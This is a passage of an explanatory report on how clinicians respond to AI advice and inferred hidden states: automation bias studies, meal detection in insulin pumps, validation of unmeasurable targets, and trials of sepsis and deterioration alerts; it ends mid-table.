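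They then saw six cases with an AI model's rating for each diagnosis. In three cases the ratings came from a standard model, and in the other three they came from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the clinicians to also see an explanation, which was a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

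| AI model | Change in accuracy without explanations (95% confidence interval) | Change in accuracy with explanations (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 points (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 points (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by almost four times as much as the standard model raised it. If those effects held on a real ward, a model without explanations would lower accuracy overall once it was biased for more than about one patient in five.

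Explanations recovered only 2.3 points of the loss, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). For the model that relied on age, the heatmaps could highlight low bone density, which should have been a warning because it has nothing to do with pneumonia. Jabbour told the university that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it conveys.

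A heatmap would probably help even less with a hidden driver of low blood pressure. It might correctly show that the program relied on the falling pressure and rising heart rate, but not that another cause would explain both equally well.

The clinicians worked from written cases, so they couldn't examine the patient again or order another test. The share of biased ratings was also much higher than a hospital would knowingly tolerate. But the clinicians didn't have a ward of other patients to look after at the same time.

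### What happened when the AI withheld its wrong predictions

One remedy is for the model to abstain when it is likely to be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians, using the same three diagnoses, in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself.

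Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned the clinicians either to see all the predictions or to have the wrong ones hidden and replaced with a message that the model "defers to you". The table covers only the diagnoses that the researchers had marked for withholding, nearly all of which were wrong.

| | Before AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions withheld |
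|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated when treatment was not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Not treated when treatment was needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Wrong predictions led clinicians to give unnecessary treatments and omit necessary ones. Withholding the predictions returned unnecessary treatment to its original level but did not reduce missed treatment. Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the diagnoses still on the screen came to mind more easily, which would be a mild form of ending the search for a diagnosis early.

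The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or a change in working pace could explain some of the rise in missed treatment. An exploratory comparison counts somewhat against this. When the model withheld predictions, missed treatment rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by 2 points among those who had. The groups also differed in age and profession, so experience with AI may not explain the difference.

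The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, so the model hid every wrong one. No real program can do that, so one used on a ward would show some wrong predictions and hide some right ones, and it would probably help less.

### Wrong advice in a simulated intensive care unit

Intensive care doctors were better at rejecting dangerous advice in a more realistic setting. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) had 38 doctors treat six patients with sepsis in a simulation suite with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor chose hourly doses of fluid and noradrenaline, saw an AI recommendation, and chose again. The researchers had written the recommendations, four of them safe and two unsafe. One unsafe recommendation was a large increase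 in noradrenaline for a patient with leaky heart valves and high blood pressure.

The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations if a machine were about to carry them out, letting through about 13 of 76. They would either stop or seek a senior opinion on 92%. They said they would also stop 29% of the safe recommendations, or about 44 of 152.

The eye-tracking glasses worked for nineteen of the doctors. These doctors looked at the AI screen 37% more often when the advice was unsafe, so they seem to have noticed that something was wrong. But they didn't look more at the explanations, the monitor, the chart or the patient. They apparently rejected the advice because the dose looked wrong, without trying to find out what had caused the AI's error.

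That approach works for an extreme dose because any intensive care doctor knows roughly what a normal dose is. It would work less well for a wrong hidden driver such as "ongoing blood loss", which is an ordinary finding after heart surgery and wouldn't look extreme. The doctors also had no time pressure and knew that nobody had yet tested the tool prospectively on patients, both of which should have made them more careful.

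*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) used a real model whose errors were less obvious. For each patient, the model finds 100 similar moments in past patients' records, compares death rates after each combination of fluid and vasopressors, and recommends the one with the lowest death rate. Across 6,928 past patients, its choices appeared better overall than the original doctors'. That advantage shrank significantly in two kinds of complex case, where the model may have done worse than the doctors.

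The researchers then gave 228 US critical care physicians between four and six complex cases each, with AI advice on all but one. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand. The advice was either the model's top recommendation, two or three options to consider, or up to three options to avoid.

| Advice | Best-rated treatment chosen | Expected if physicians always followed the advice |
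|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommendation | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three kinds of advice made a statistically significant difference compared with no advice. But physicians who saw a single recommended treatment did significantly better than those who saw treatments to avoid, even though the recommended treatment was usually not the best one.

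Physicians still showed some automation bias. They chose the model's exact recommendation 26.8% of the time when they had seen it, compared with 8.0% when they hadn't, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor. However, many of those who received poor advice modified it instead of accepting or ignoring it, for example by following the fluid recommendation but adjusting the vasopressor. In a secondary analysis, plans close to the advice were much more likely to be the best-rated treatment than plans further from it.

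This is encouraging because it suggests an imperfect recommendation can prompt a doctor to think again, but the finding may not carry over to hidden drivers. A doctor can give half the suggested fluid, but can't make a similar adjustment to an inference of "bleeding" when the real cause is relaxed blood vessels. The experts' ratings are also a stand-in for what would have happened to the patients.

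### Experience, training and time pressure

Experience reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

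Training in AI doesn't fully protect clinicians either. The trial in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half the physicians received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the cases, and their diagnostic scores were 14 percentage points lower than the other group's after adjustment.

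In other settings the effect is smaller. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples before and after seeing an AI's estimate. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments (7%), while correct advice fixed a wrong one in 29. Time pressure did not make the experts give in to wrong advice more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

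Real clinics may differ from all of these experiments. A randomised trial in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment of their patients with notes by doctors who had not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, so the doctors probably weren't just copying the chatbot. The comparison did not test how they would respond to wrong advice.

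The effort that checking requires may explain some of these differences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's labels and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work. A pathologist can look at the slide again in seconds, whereas ruling out internal bleeding may take a scan, a blood test and an hour of watching the drains. Clinicians could therefore be especially prone to automation bias when they review inferred hidden drivers, though this too is an inference from other tasks.

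### Ignoring correct advice

A clinician who distrusts every alert makes the opposite mistake. In the bleeding example, staff who grew tired of the 98 false alerts and began ignoring every alert would also ignore the alerts for 18 patients who were bleeding. Doctors in the simulated intensive care unit showed a milder form of this distrust and would have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. Some of those refusals may have been reasonable, because doctors legitimately disagree about doses in sepsis.

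*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) also suggests that clinicians can fail to benefit from good advice. The study randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases using either their usual resources alone or those resources plus a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

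Part of that gap may come from physicians rejecting correct answers, and part from physicians not asking the model the right questions, since the researchers gave them access to it but did not show them its diagnosis. The experiment therefore gives only an upper limit on how much the physicians lost by ignoring good advice.

### How an insulin pump infers a meal

Automated insulin delivery changes doses without a clinician reviewing them. People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, so they must inject it or wear a pump. In an automated system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose, typically every five minutes, and a program adjusts the pump. Most commercial systems need the user to report each meal and estimate its carbohydrate. Fully automated systems treat the meal as a hidden driver and infer it, and the pump acts on that inference without anyone checking it.

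*On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* (Ibrahim, Beneyto and colleagues, 2026) reviews 69 studies of how to detect meals from glucose readings. Some programs use simple rules, such as declaring a meal when glucose rises faster than a threshold for several readings. Others learn the pattern of a meal from past recordings. A third group uses a state-space model to predict glucose from the insulin already delivered. If measured glucose stays above the prediction, these programs attribute the excess to food.

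As an example of the last approach, suppose the model predicts that glucose will stay at 6.0 mmol/L, but the next four readings are 6.2, 6.6, 7.2 and 7.9. The program adds up the differences (0.2, 0.6, 1.2 and 1.9) and registers a meal when the total passes 3, which happens at the fourth reading. A lower threshold would detect the meal sooner but would also register more false meals because of noise.

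The typical program in the review detected 88% of meals, and 93% of its detections were correct. For someone who eats three meals a day, that would mean roughly one false detection every five days. These detections are much more reliable than the alerts in the bleeding example, partly because meals are so common.

Meal detection usually took 25 to 40 minutes, and injected insulin then needs more time to act. Glucose therefore rises higher than if the user had announced the meal and taken insulin beforehand. In several simulation studies, fully automated systems detected most meals but still kept glucose in range less of the time than systems with announced meals.

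### When a sensor fault looks like food

The program relies only on the sensor's reading, so anything that raises the reading can look like a meal. *Monitoring of Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* reports that paracetamol falsely raised the readings of several older sensor models, and that a later Dexcom sensor blocks this effect at recommended doses. High-dose vitamin C can still affect some sensors, according to *Continuous Glucose Monitoring for Metabolic Phenotyping and Precision Nutrition*. *Dynamic Interference Testing* warns, without reporting injured patients, that a falsely high reading could lead to unnecessary insulin and then to hypoglycaemia, a dangerously low glucose level.

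*Caregiver Burden and an Artifact-Associated Glycemic Instability Cycle* describes the opposite error in a child who wore a glucose sensor. When someone sleeps on the sensor, the pressure reduces blood flow around it and the reading drops. The child's system responded to these false lows by reducing or stopping insulin. The child's glucose then often rose too high, possibly because of the missing insulin, and several times someone had to intervene to bring it down.

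The reading recovers when the child rolls over, just as it would if the low had been real and stopping the insulin had corrected it, so the recovery can seem to confirm the false low. A program that infers meals could also mistake the rapid climb from a false low for the start of a meal. The case report doesn't describe this second mistake, but the mechanism is plausible.

A second sensor can help distinguish a meal from a sensor fault. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a system that runs a separate model on each of two sensors and compares the results. It infers a meal if both show an unexplained rise and suspects a fault if only one does. However, detection took up to 58 minutes, and the method would not catch a drug that affected both sensors the same way.

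### How limits on the dose contain the error

Developers expect some inferences to be wrong, so they limit how the pump can act on them. A program may cap each dose, subtract the insulin that is still active from earlier doses, or give less when it estimates a lower probability of a meal. One system in the review starts with a small dose proportional to the probability of a meal and the person's usual daily insulin.

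Suppose a program mistakes a sensor fault for a 60-gram meal. If the user needs one unit of insulin for every 10 grams, the full dose would be six units. If each unit lowers glucose by 2 mmol/L, six units without food would be enough to take someone from 8 mmol/L to zero, which could be fatal. If the program instead capped each dose at two units minus any insulin still active, and one unit was active from earlier, it would give only one more. The two units together would lower glucose from 8 to 4 mmol/L, which is close to the bottom of the normal range but much less dangerous.

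The cap also leaves a person who really has eaten 60 grams with too little insulin at first. The program can add more as glucose keeps rising, but it cannot take back insulin that the pump has already delivered. So it makes sense for developers to accept some high readings in return for fewer dangerous lows.

This works because the system measures glucose again within minutes and can deliver treatment in small steps, whereas a surgeon can't reopen a chest in small steps to check whether a bleeding alert was right.

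The limits don't always prevent harm. In one simulation study that Ibrahim and colleagues review, automatic meal detection increased the time with low glucose from 3.1% to 5.8% in one group of virtual patients. It also increased the time in the target range from 37% to 53%.

### Trials of insulin delivery without meal announcements

Trials in people have been more reassuring about low glucose. In *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation*, Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues (2023) compared a system that detects meals with one that doesn't, when users did not announce their meals. The system detected 83.3% of meals after an average of 25.9 minutes, and 16.6% of its detections were false. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, time above range in the four hours after a meal was 10.8 percentage points lower with meal detection, with no increase in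 time below range.

*Fully closed-loop systems* describes a camp study, Pancreas4ALL, in which 16 adolescents spent three days in each of three modes, one of them without meal announcements. Average time in range was 80% to 83% in every mode, and glucose below 3.0 mmol/L was no more common without announcements. The study was too small to rule out modest differences.

In the larger CLOSE IT trial, by Wilkinson, Nanayakkara and colleagues, described in *Glycemic Outcomes During Outpatient Use of Automated Insulin Delivery Without Meal Announcement*, adults with type 1 diabetes used an open-source automated insulin delivery system at home. *Insulin aspart compared with faster aspart* reports that the system without meal announcements was non-inferior to the same system with them, meaning any disadvantage was smaller than a limit the researchers had set. The comparison lasted 12 weeks. In their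 ANZCTR trial registry entry for a follow-on study, the investigators acknowledge that this is too short to show how well the system works in long-term everyday use.

Results depend a good deal on the system and the meal. In *Fully closed‐loop control with ultra‐rapid versus standard insulin lispro*, adults ate a standard meal without announcing it to the system or taking insulin for it themselves. Over the next eight hours, their glucose was in range 40% of the time with standard insulin and 49% with the faster insulin, a difference that could be due to chance. They spent little time with low glucose, so the harm from the missed announcement was mainly high glucose.

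Full automation may be most useful for people who otherwise have poor glucose control. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a crossover trial in 26 adults on dialysis, who spent 20 days on a fully automated system and 20 days on their usual insulin. Their glucose was in range 53% of the time with the system and 38% without it, and they spent slightly less time with low glucose. One patient had a severe glucose low during the automated period, but the algorithm was not running at the time.

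## How to validate an inference whose target cannot be measured directly

People who wear an insulin pump can report when they have eaten, so researchers can count how many of the meals a program detects are real. Nobody has a similar record of blood lost inside a patient's chest. Developers of a program that infers this bleeding therefore have to combine several kinds of test, some much easier to pass than others.

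### Reconstruction and simulated patients

The easiest test is whether the model reproduces its input signals. A bad fit can rule a model out, but several explanations may fit equally well, as with bleeding and relaxed vessels.

Developers can also check whether the program correctly estimates the blood loss they set for simulated patients, but this can't reveal a mistake in the program's equations if the simulator uses the same ones.

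A tougher test uses a simulator that includes something the program leaves out. Suppose the program has no term for leaky capillaries, and the developers simulate a patient who leaks 5 ml of plasma a minute into the tissues but isn't bleeding. If the program reports a blood loss of 5 ml a minute, it has estimated the rate correctly but mistaken the leak for bleeding. The developers have then found the error before it leads to an unnecessary transfusion in a real patient.

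### Expert labels that depend on the same signals

Comparing the program with expert opinion tests it on real patients, but the test can be circular. Suppose two doctors label a recording "bleeding" whenever the pressure falls and the heart speeds up, and the program relies on the same two signals. The program might agree with them 95% of the time, yet all three would miss a bleeding patient whose beta-blocker keeps the heart slow. Labels are more useful when the experts can't see the program's output and use evidence it lacks, such as drains, scans and the surgeon's notes. The experts who labelled the iCVS recordings had some such evidence, including recorded blood loss where available.

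Even independent labels contain errors. Moorman (2022), in *The principles of whole-hospital predictive analytics monitoring for clinical medicine*, gives the example of an automated search of medical records that finds 70% of the patients with an illness, and 70% of the patients it labels as ill actually are. If 100 of 10,000 patients have the illness, the search labels 70 of them correctly, misses 30 and wrongly labels 30 others. Moorman is concerned about using such labels to train programs, but they would also distort a test. A perfect program would flag all 100 ill patients, and 30 of those flags would be counted as errors because the search had missed those patients. Moorman recommends that clinicians review the charts instead.

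### Predicting evidence the program never received

Developers can also hide a measurement from the program, use the inferred blood loss to predict it, and compare the prediction with the actual measurement. If the program reports that a patient has lost 300 ml since noon, there should be blood in the drains or a collection on a scan. Gilpin's test, which hid the recording of the mother's breathing, worked this way. The hidden measurement needs to be a different kind of evidence from the program's inputs. Hiding every tenth pressure reading would be a weak test, because the readings on either side nearly determine the missing one.

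Good evidence can still have more than one cause. Suppose a patient has 5 litres of blood containing 100 grams of haemoglobin per litre, and a nurse gives a litre of saline. If all the saline stayed in the vessels, the concentration would drop to 83 grams per litre without any bleeding. A study that used falling haemoglobin as evidence of bleeding would have to record the fluid given and allow for its effect.

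### Comparing the estimate with a reference

A reference measurement, even in only some patients, lets researchers quantify the error. Bias is the average difference between the estimate and the reference. The 95% limits of agreement are the bias plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations of the differences. Neither figure directly measures whether the program can track a change.

For example, suppose four thermodilution readings put a patient's cardiac output at 5, 4, 3 and then 4 litres a minute. One monitor reads 6, 5, 4 and 5. It has a bias of 1 litre a minute, but it shows both the fall and the recovery. Another monitor reads 4 every time. Its bias is zero and its limits of agreement are about ±1.6 litres a minute, but it misses a 40% fall. The first monitor is clearly better for noticing that a patient is getting worse.

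Squara and Waldmann recommend analysing steady, rising and falling periods separately. They note that clinical practice usually lacks a true gold standard, so researchers may need one reference for accuracy and another for speed of response. They also want an independent assessor to decide which stretches of a recording to discard as faulty, because those choices can change the result. The assessor shouldn't know which device produced the recording.

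The reference also has errors. If the program and the reference each have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 litres, their differences will have a standard deviation of about 0.7 litres, which makes the program look less accurate than it is. Errors that they share make it look more accurate than it is, because those errors cancel when one value is subtracted from the other.

### Changing something on purpose

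A perturbation test is a deliberate, known change to the patient or system. In a fluid challenge, staff give a known volume of fluid quickly and watch the response. The program in the first worked example converted each 1 mmHg change in pressure to 50 ml of blood, so 250 ml of fluid should raise the pressure by 5 mmHg. If the pressure rises by only 2.5 mmHg, and nothing else has changed, the program has been reporting half the true blood loss, an error that could not have been found from the falling pressure alone.

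A fluid challenge tests the size of the estimate better than its cause, since fluid can also raise the pressure of a patient whose vessels have relaxed. A passive leg raise adds a different check. Staff lift the patient's legs, which moves blood towards the heart without changing the total blood volume, and the effect reverses when they lower the legs. An estimate of how well the heart is filling should therefore change, while an estimate of blood loss should not.

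Perturbations can be very revealing, as when a muscle-blocking drug made depth-of-anaesthesia monitors indicate unconsciousness in volunteers who were awake.

### A checklist for models that predict the effect of treatment

*Rethinking World Models for Biosignals* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an Intervention-Effect Validation Checklist for models that predict how a patient's signals will respond to treatment. Such a model needs an input that a person could have set differently, such as a drug dose. Four of the nine models the paper reviews have no such input. Two of those four use changes in diagnosis labels instead, but doctors don't choose which diseases a patient has.

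The first item on the checklist is whether the model predicts when an effect will appear, even if the delay varies. Bao and colleagues cite a muscle-blocking drug whose effect lags behind its concentration in the blood by different amounts in different people. A researcher who measured the effect too early would wrongly conclude that the drug did nothing.

Developers should also check whether the model can separate the effect of a treatment from other influences, including the condition that prompted it. For example, doctors often give fluid because a patient's blood pressure is falling. The pressure may be lower ten minutes later even though the fluid helped, so a model could wrongly learn that fluid lowers blood pressure. Developers should compare the predicted effects with the results of controlled interventions where these exist. Otherwise, they should state their assumptions and estimate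 how much an unrecorded influence could change the conclusion.

Developers should check whether giving the model information about the treatment improves its forecasts. Suppose a model predicts blood pressure ten minutes ahead with a typical error of 3.0 mmHg when it is given information about an infusion and 3.1 mmHg when it isn't. Its forecasts may be accurate, but they make almost no use of the infusion information. The two tests should otherwise use the same past data and forecasting period.

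Another item on the checklist is whether the predicted response depends on the patient's state beforehand. Bao and colleagues cite a study of more than 10,000 electrical pulses to the brains of 36 people with epilepsy, in which brain activity before a pulse helped to predict the response to it. A fluid challenge may similarly affect a patient differently if they have already lost a lot of blood. The checklist is still a proposal, and Bao and colleagues did not apply it to any models.

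### Six validation targets for an estimated physiological state

Gomez Uncu (2026), in *Operationalizing the physiological state (P) in nonlinear behavioral systems*, offers a broader scheme. The paper is theoretical, and its subject is an unmeasured bodily state that might help explain why a person behaves differently in similar circumstances. But its six validation targets also suit a program that infers bleeding:

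| Target | Question for the bleeding program |
|---|---|
| Indicator adequacy | Are the pressure and heart rate recordings clean, frequent and reliable enough? |
| Observation-model validity | Do the signals determine the blood loss under the model's assumptions? |
| Temporal validity | Do changes in the estimate come from the patient, and not from a drifting sensor? |
| Construct validity | Does the estimate agree with independent signs of bleeding, and can it be told apart from relaxed vessels or pain? |
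| Prospective and incremental value | Does it predict later events better than pressure and heart rate alone? |
| Generalisability | Does it hold up in later patients, other groups and other hospitals? |

Two common shortcuts would make these tests too easy. The first is to use data recorded after the moment being estimated. An estimate of bleeding at 2 pm that uses readings up to 3 pm may reconstruct the bleeding well, but it doesn't show what staff could have learned from the program at 2 pm. The second is to split overlapping stretches of a recording randomly between training and testing, which puts some of the same readings in both. Gomez Uncu recommends holding out later periods to test forecasts within a patient, and whole patients to test whether the model works for new people.

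The most useful part of the scheme is its list of results that count against a model, such as a simpler model doing equally well. Gomez Uncu also rules out reinterpreting a failed test as evidence of some other hidden state. Without this rule, a developer could always say afterwards that the program must have detected something else, because nobody can see the hidden state.

### A validation plan for "ongoing blood loss"

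Suppose a team wants to validate a bleeding alert for adults in the first 12 hours after heart surgery. The alert is supposed to mean that the patient is losing at least 5 ml of blood a minute. Before collecting any data, the team publishes the plan below. The limits in it are illustrative, and a real team would base them on the harm each error could cause.

| Part of the plan | What the team does | The program fails if |
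|---|---|---|
| Reference | Checks every patient for bleeding on a fixed schedule | It detects fewer than 80% of the bleeding patients |
| Perturbation | Withdraws blood at 30 ml a minute before surgery | The estimate is outside 20–40 ml a minute in more than one patient in ten |
| Negative control | Studies drug-induced falls in pressure in patients who aren't bleeding | More than 5% of them set off an alert |
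| Subgroups and drugs | Analyses each important group separately | It detects fewer than 70% of the bleeding patients in any group |
| Simple comparison | Tests a rule based on pressure and heart rate | The program is no more accurate than the rule |

As a reference standard for bleeding, staff measure how much haemoglobin the drains collect, because not all the fluid in them is blood. They also use ultrasound to look for blood pooling in the chest, and surgeons record what they find if they reopen the chest. Clinicians who haven't seen the pressure traces or the program's output then decide who was bleeding. They must also assess patients who had no alert. Suppose the program alerts for 50 patients, 40 of whom are bleeding, so 80% of its alerts are correct. If the team then finds 60 more bleeding patients among those without an alert, the program detected only 40% of the patients who were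 bleeding.

The perturbation can use a procedure in which an anaesthetist removes blood just before surgery and returns it later. If it is safe for the patient, the anaesthetist could take 150 ml over five minutes before starting any replacement fluid. The estimate should rise to about 30 ml a minute. The anaesthetist then keeps withdrawing blood while giving fluid at the same rate. If the estimate drops to zero, the program is measuring the net change in volume, and its output shouldn't be called "ongoing blood loss". These patients are under anaesthesia and haven't yet had the operation, so a good result wouldn't guarantee the same accuracy afterwards.

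The negative control tests whether a measure responds only to the thing it is meant to measure, which *A Framework for Selecting and Assessing Wearable Sensors* calls discriminant validity. A drug that relaxes the blood vessels is ideal because it can lower blood pressure and speed up the heart without any blood loss. The team can study dose increases that staff had already planned, so it doesn't need to give extra drugs. If none of 60 such increases sets off an alert, the true false-alert rate is probably below 5%. Leg raises provide a second negative control.

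The separate analyses should cover patients on beta-blockers or noradrenaline, which can hide the usual signs of bleeding, and those with pacemakers, weak hearts, irregular rhythms or severe infections. Small groups give imprecise estimates. If ten patients on beta-blockers bleed and the program detects nine of them, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. Detecting 90 out of 100 would narrow the interval to about 82% to 95%, but if 5% of patients on beta-blockers bleed, the team would need about 2,000 of them to find 100 who do. Leaving some groups out of the program's approved use may be more realistic.

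The team also has to decide in advance what a failure would mean. If the program detects most bleeding but also responds to the vessel-relaxing drug, it might still be useful as a warning that the circulation is getting worse. That would be a new claim, which the team would have to test on new patients. Repeating the study at another hospital would also help, although the results can agree just because both hospitals have similar habits of care.

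### A trial of heart rate monitoring in premature babies

An accurate program may still fail to help patients, for example if staff already know what it reports. Researchers can test whether it helps by randomly assigning patients to care with or without it. Moorman, Carlo and colleagues did this in *Mortality reduction by heart rate characteristic monitoring* (2011), with 3,003 babies in nine intensive care units who weighed less than 1,500 grams at birth.

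The HeRO monitor checks for a heart rate that varies unusually little but briefly slows at times, a pattern that can appear before doctors diagnose sepsis. It combines three statistics of the time between heartbeats into an index of the baby's risk of sepsis over the next 24 hours, expressed as a multiple of the average risk. The monitor calculated the index for every baby but displayed it for only half. The researchers advised staff to examine the baby and consider blood tests if the index rose, but didn't require any particular action.

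| Outcome | Index displayed | Index hidden | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days alive and off a ventilator, out of 120 (main outcome) | 95.9 | 93.6 | 0.08 |
| Deaths | 8.1% | 10.2% | 0.04 |
| Deaths within 30 days of a first proven sepsis | 10.0% | 16.1% | 0.01 |
| Blood cultures for suspected sepsis, per month | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.05 |
| Days on antibiotics | 15.7 | 15.0 | 0.31 |

One fewer death for every 48 babies monitored would be a large benefit. The evidence is good but not conclusive, because the main outcome did not reach statistical significance and deaths were one of four secondary outcomes. The 95% confidence interval for the hazard ratio runs from 0.61 to 0.99, and its upper end is only just below 1, the value that means no effect. Staff knew which babies had the display and may have watched them more closely. Two of the researchers held shares in the company that makes the monitor,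 although an independent statistician did the analysis.

Moorman and colleagues did not study how the display reduced deaths. They could not measure whether staff diagnosed sepsis sooner, because nobody knows when an infection begins. There is some indirect evidence: the display group had 30 fewer deaths overall, and 25 fewer in the 30 days after a first proven sepsis, while the number of babies with proven sepsis was similar in both groups. Earlier treatment of sepsis could explain this, but so could better care for babies already known to be ill.

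Later accounts are more confident. *Cost-effectiveness analysis of heart rate characteristics monitoring to improve survival* cites a follow-up analysis in which deaths after infection fell from 19.6% to 11.8%. In 2022, Moorman wrote that the mechanism was "as intended" and that, unless someone repeats the trial, "there can be no gainsaying the result". This claim is too strong for a trial that did not show a significant improvement in its main outcome. Moorman also wrote that blood cultures did not increase significantly, although the original paper reported a 10% increase and described it as a drawback of the monitoring.

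The index is better established as a measure of risk than as a specific sign of sepsis. Its predictions agreed well with how often proven sepsis followed, but Moorman notes that the same heart rate pattern occurs with bleeding, breathing difficulty and necrotising enterocolitis, a serious bowel disease. According to *Diagnosis and Management of Neonatal Bacterial Sepsis*, the baby's gestational age also strongly affects how often high and low readings are right.

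### Automatic alerts to rapid-response teams

In 2026, Nahass and colleagues published a study of the Epic Deterioration Index, which estimates a hospital patient's risk of serious decline without naming a cause. Pennic reports in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (2026) that the index combines 31 items from the patient's record, including vital signs, laboratory results and nursing assessments, and updates every 15 minutes. When the score passes 60, the system notifies the hospital's rapid-response team, critical care staff who can come to the bedside. It suppresses the alert if the patient is already in intensive care, is receiving comfort care or has had a similar alert within six hours.

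The study covered 23,132 high-risk patients in 11 hospitals. According to RWJBarnabas Health (2026), which runs the hospitals, deaths fell from 23.1% before the system was introduced to 18.6% afterwards. After adjustment for patients' risk, the odds of death were 18% lower. The share of stays in which staff called the rapid-response team rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, while transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly.

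A before-and-after comparison can't prove that the alerts caused the improvement, although Pennic writes that the study "proved" it. The unadjusted figures imply a 24% reduction in the odds of death, so differences between the patients seem to account for part of the drop. Other improvements in care during those years could account for more of it.

The high-risk group may also have changed. If training led nurses to record more warning signs, more patients with milder illness could have reached a score of 60. Adding 240 survivors to every 1,000 patients in the earlier group would lower the death rate from 23.1% to 18.6% without preventing any deaths. Risk adjustment should remove some of this effect, but only to the extent that it captures how ill the patients really were.

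The size of the improvement is another reason for caution. Team calls rose by about 12 percentage points and deaths fell by 4.5. If the extra calls alone explained the fall, more than one in three would have had to save a life. Some of the benefit more likely came from earlier calls, staff training or changes unrelated to the alerts. The researchers credit the whole package, including education and greater awareness among staff.

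Where a randomised trial isn't possible, researchers can compare patients just above the alert threshold with patients just below it. A patient who scores 61 is probably much like one who scores 59, but only the first sets off an alert. This design, called regression discontinuity, gives stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison, though mainly about patients close to the threshold. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* used it to study alerts from the same index on four hospital wards.

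### How a wrongly named alert can still save lives

An alert can help patients even if it often gives the wrong cause, because it prompts staff to examine them. Suppose a program reports "ongoing blood loss" for 100 patients. Of these, 30 are bleeding, 40 have a failing heart, 20 have relaxed blood vessels and 10 are fine. If staff examine all 100, they may find and treat the problem in up to 90. A trial could then show fewer deaths even though the program was wrong about 70 of them.

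If staff responded by giving blood or fluid, they would treat the right problem in only 30 patients and might seriously harm the 40 with a failing heart. The trial would not have tested that response, so its result would support examining patients after an alert but not transfusing them. CONCERN, the warning system based on nurses' records, reduced deaths in its trial without naming a physiological cause.

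A raised HeRO index can still mean a low absolute risk of sepsis. The babies' average risk of proven sepsis was 0.62% a day, so an index of 4 corresponds to a risk of about 2.5%. Roughly 39 out of 40 babies with that reading would not have proven sepsis within a day. The reading is a good reason to examine the baby, but weak grounds for giving antibiotics without further evidence. In *Heart rate analysis in neonatal sepsis*, Sullivan and Fairchild (2024) warn that heart rate and oxygen levels can be unstable in premature babies without sepsis, and that overuse of antibiotics is harmful. They advise doctors to consider all the clinical and laboratory evidence before starting treatment.

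According to *Introducing heart rate variability monitoring combined with biomarker screening*, a hospital in Rotterdam included a blood test in its guideline for heart rate monitoring. When the heart rate index rises more than two points above a baby's usual level, doctors can consider the test, which checks for signs of inflammation and typically takes less than 90 minutes. If the result is high, they take a blood culture and start antibiotics.

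Gomez Uncu treats prediction, treatment choice and causal explanation as separate claims that each need their own evidence. To justify basing treatment on the named cause, researchers would need to compare that approach with a simpler one. For example, they could randomly assign wards to receive the same alerts worded either as "ongoing blood loss" or as "check this patient", then count deaths, missed bleeding and unnecessary transfusions in each group.

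## Clinician oversight, display design and regulation

An alert worded "check this patient" leaves staff to decide what to check, often within minutes and with other patients waiting. The most useful checks are those that could expose a faulty signal or add evidence the program didn't have.

### Checking an alert for inferred bleeding

If a program reports "possible ongoing blood loss" three hours after heart surgery, a nurse and a doctor could do these checks in about ten minutes. The times are illustrative, and a hospital would need to test the protocol before adopting it.

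| Time | What staff check | What they might find |
|---|---|---|
| First minute | The patient and the drains | Danger that needs immediate treatment |
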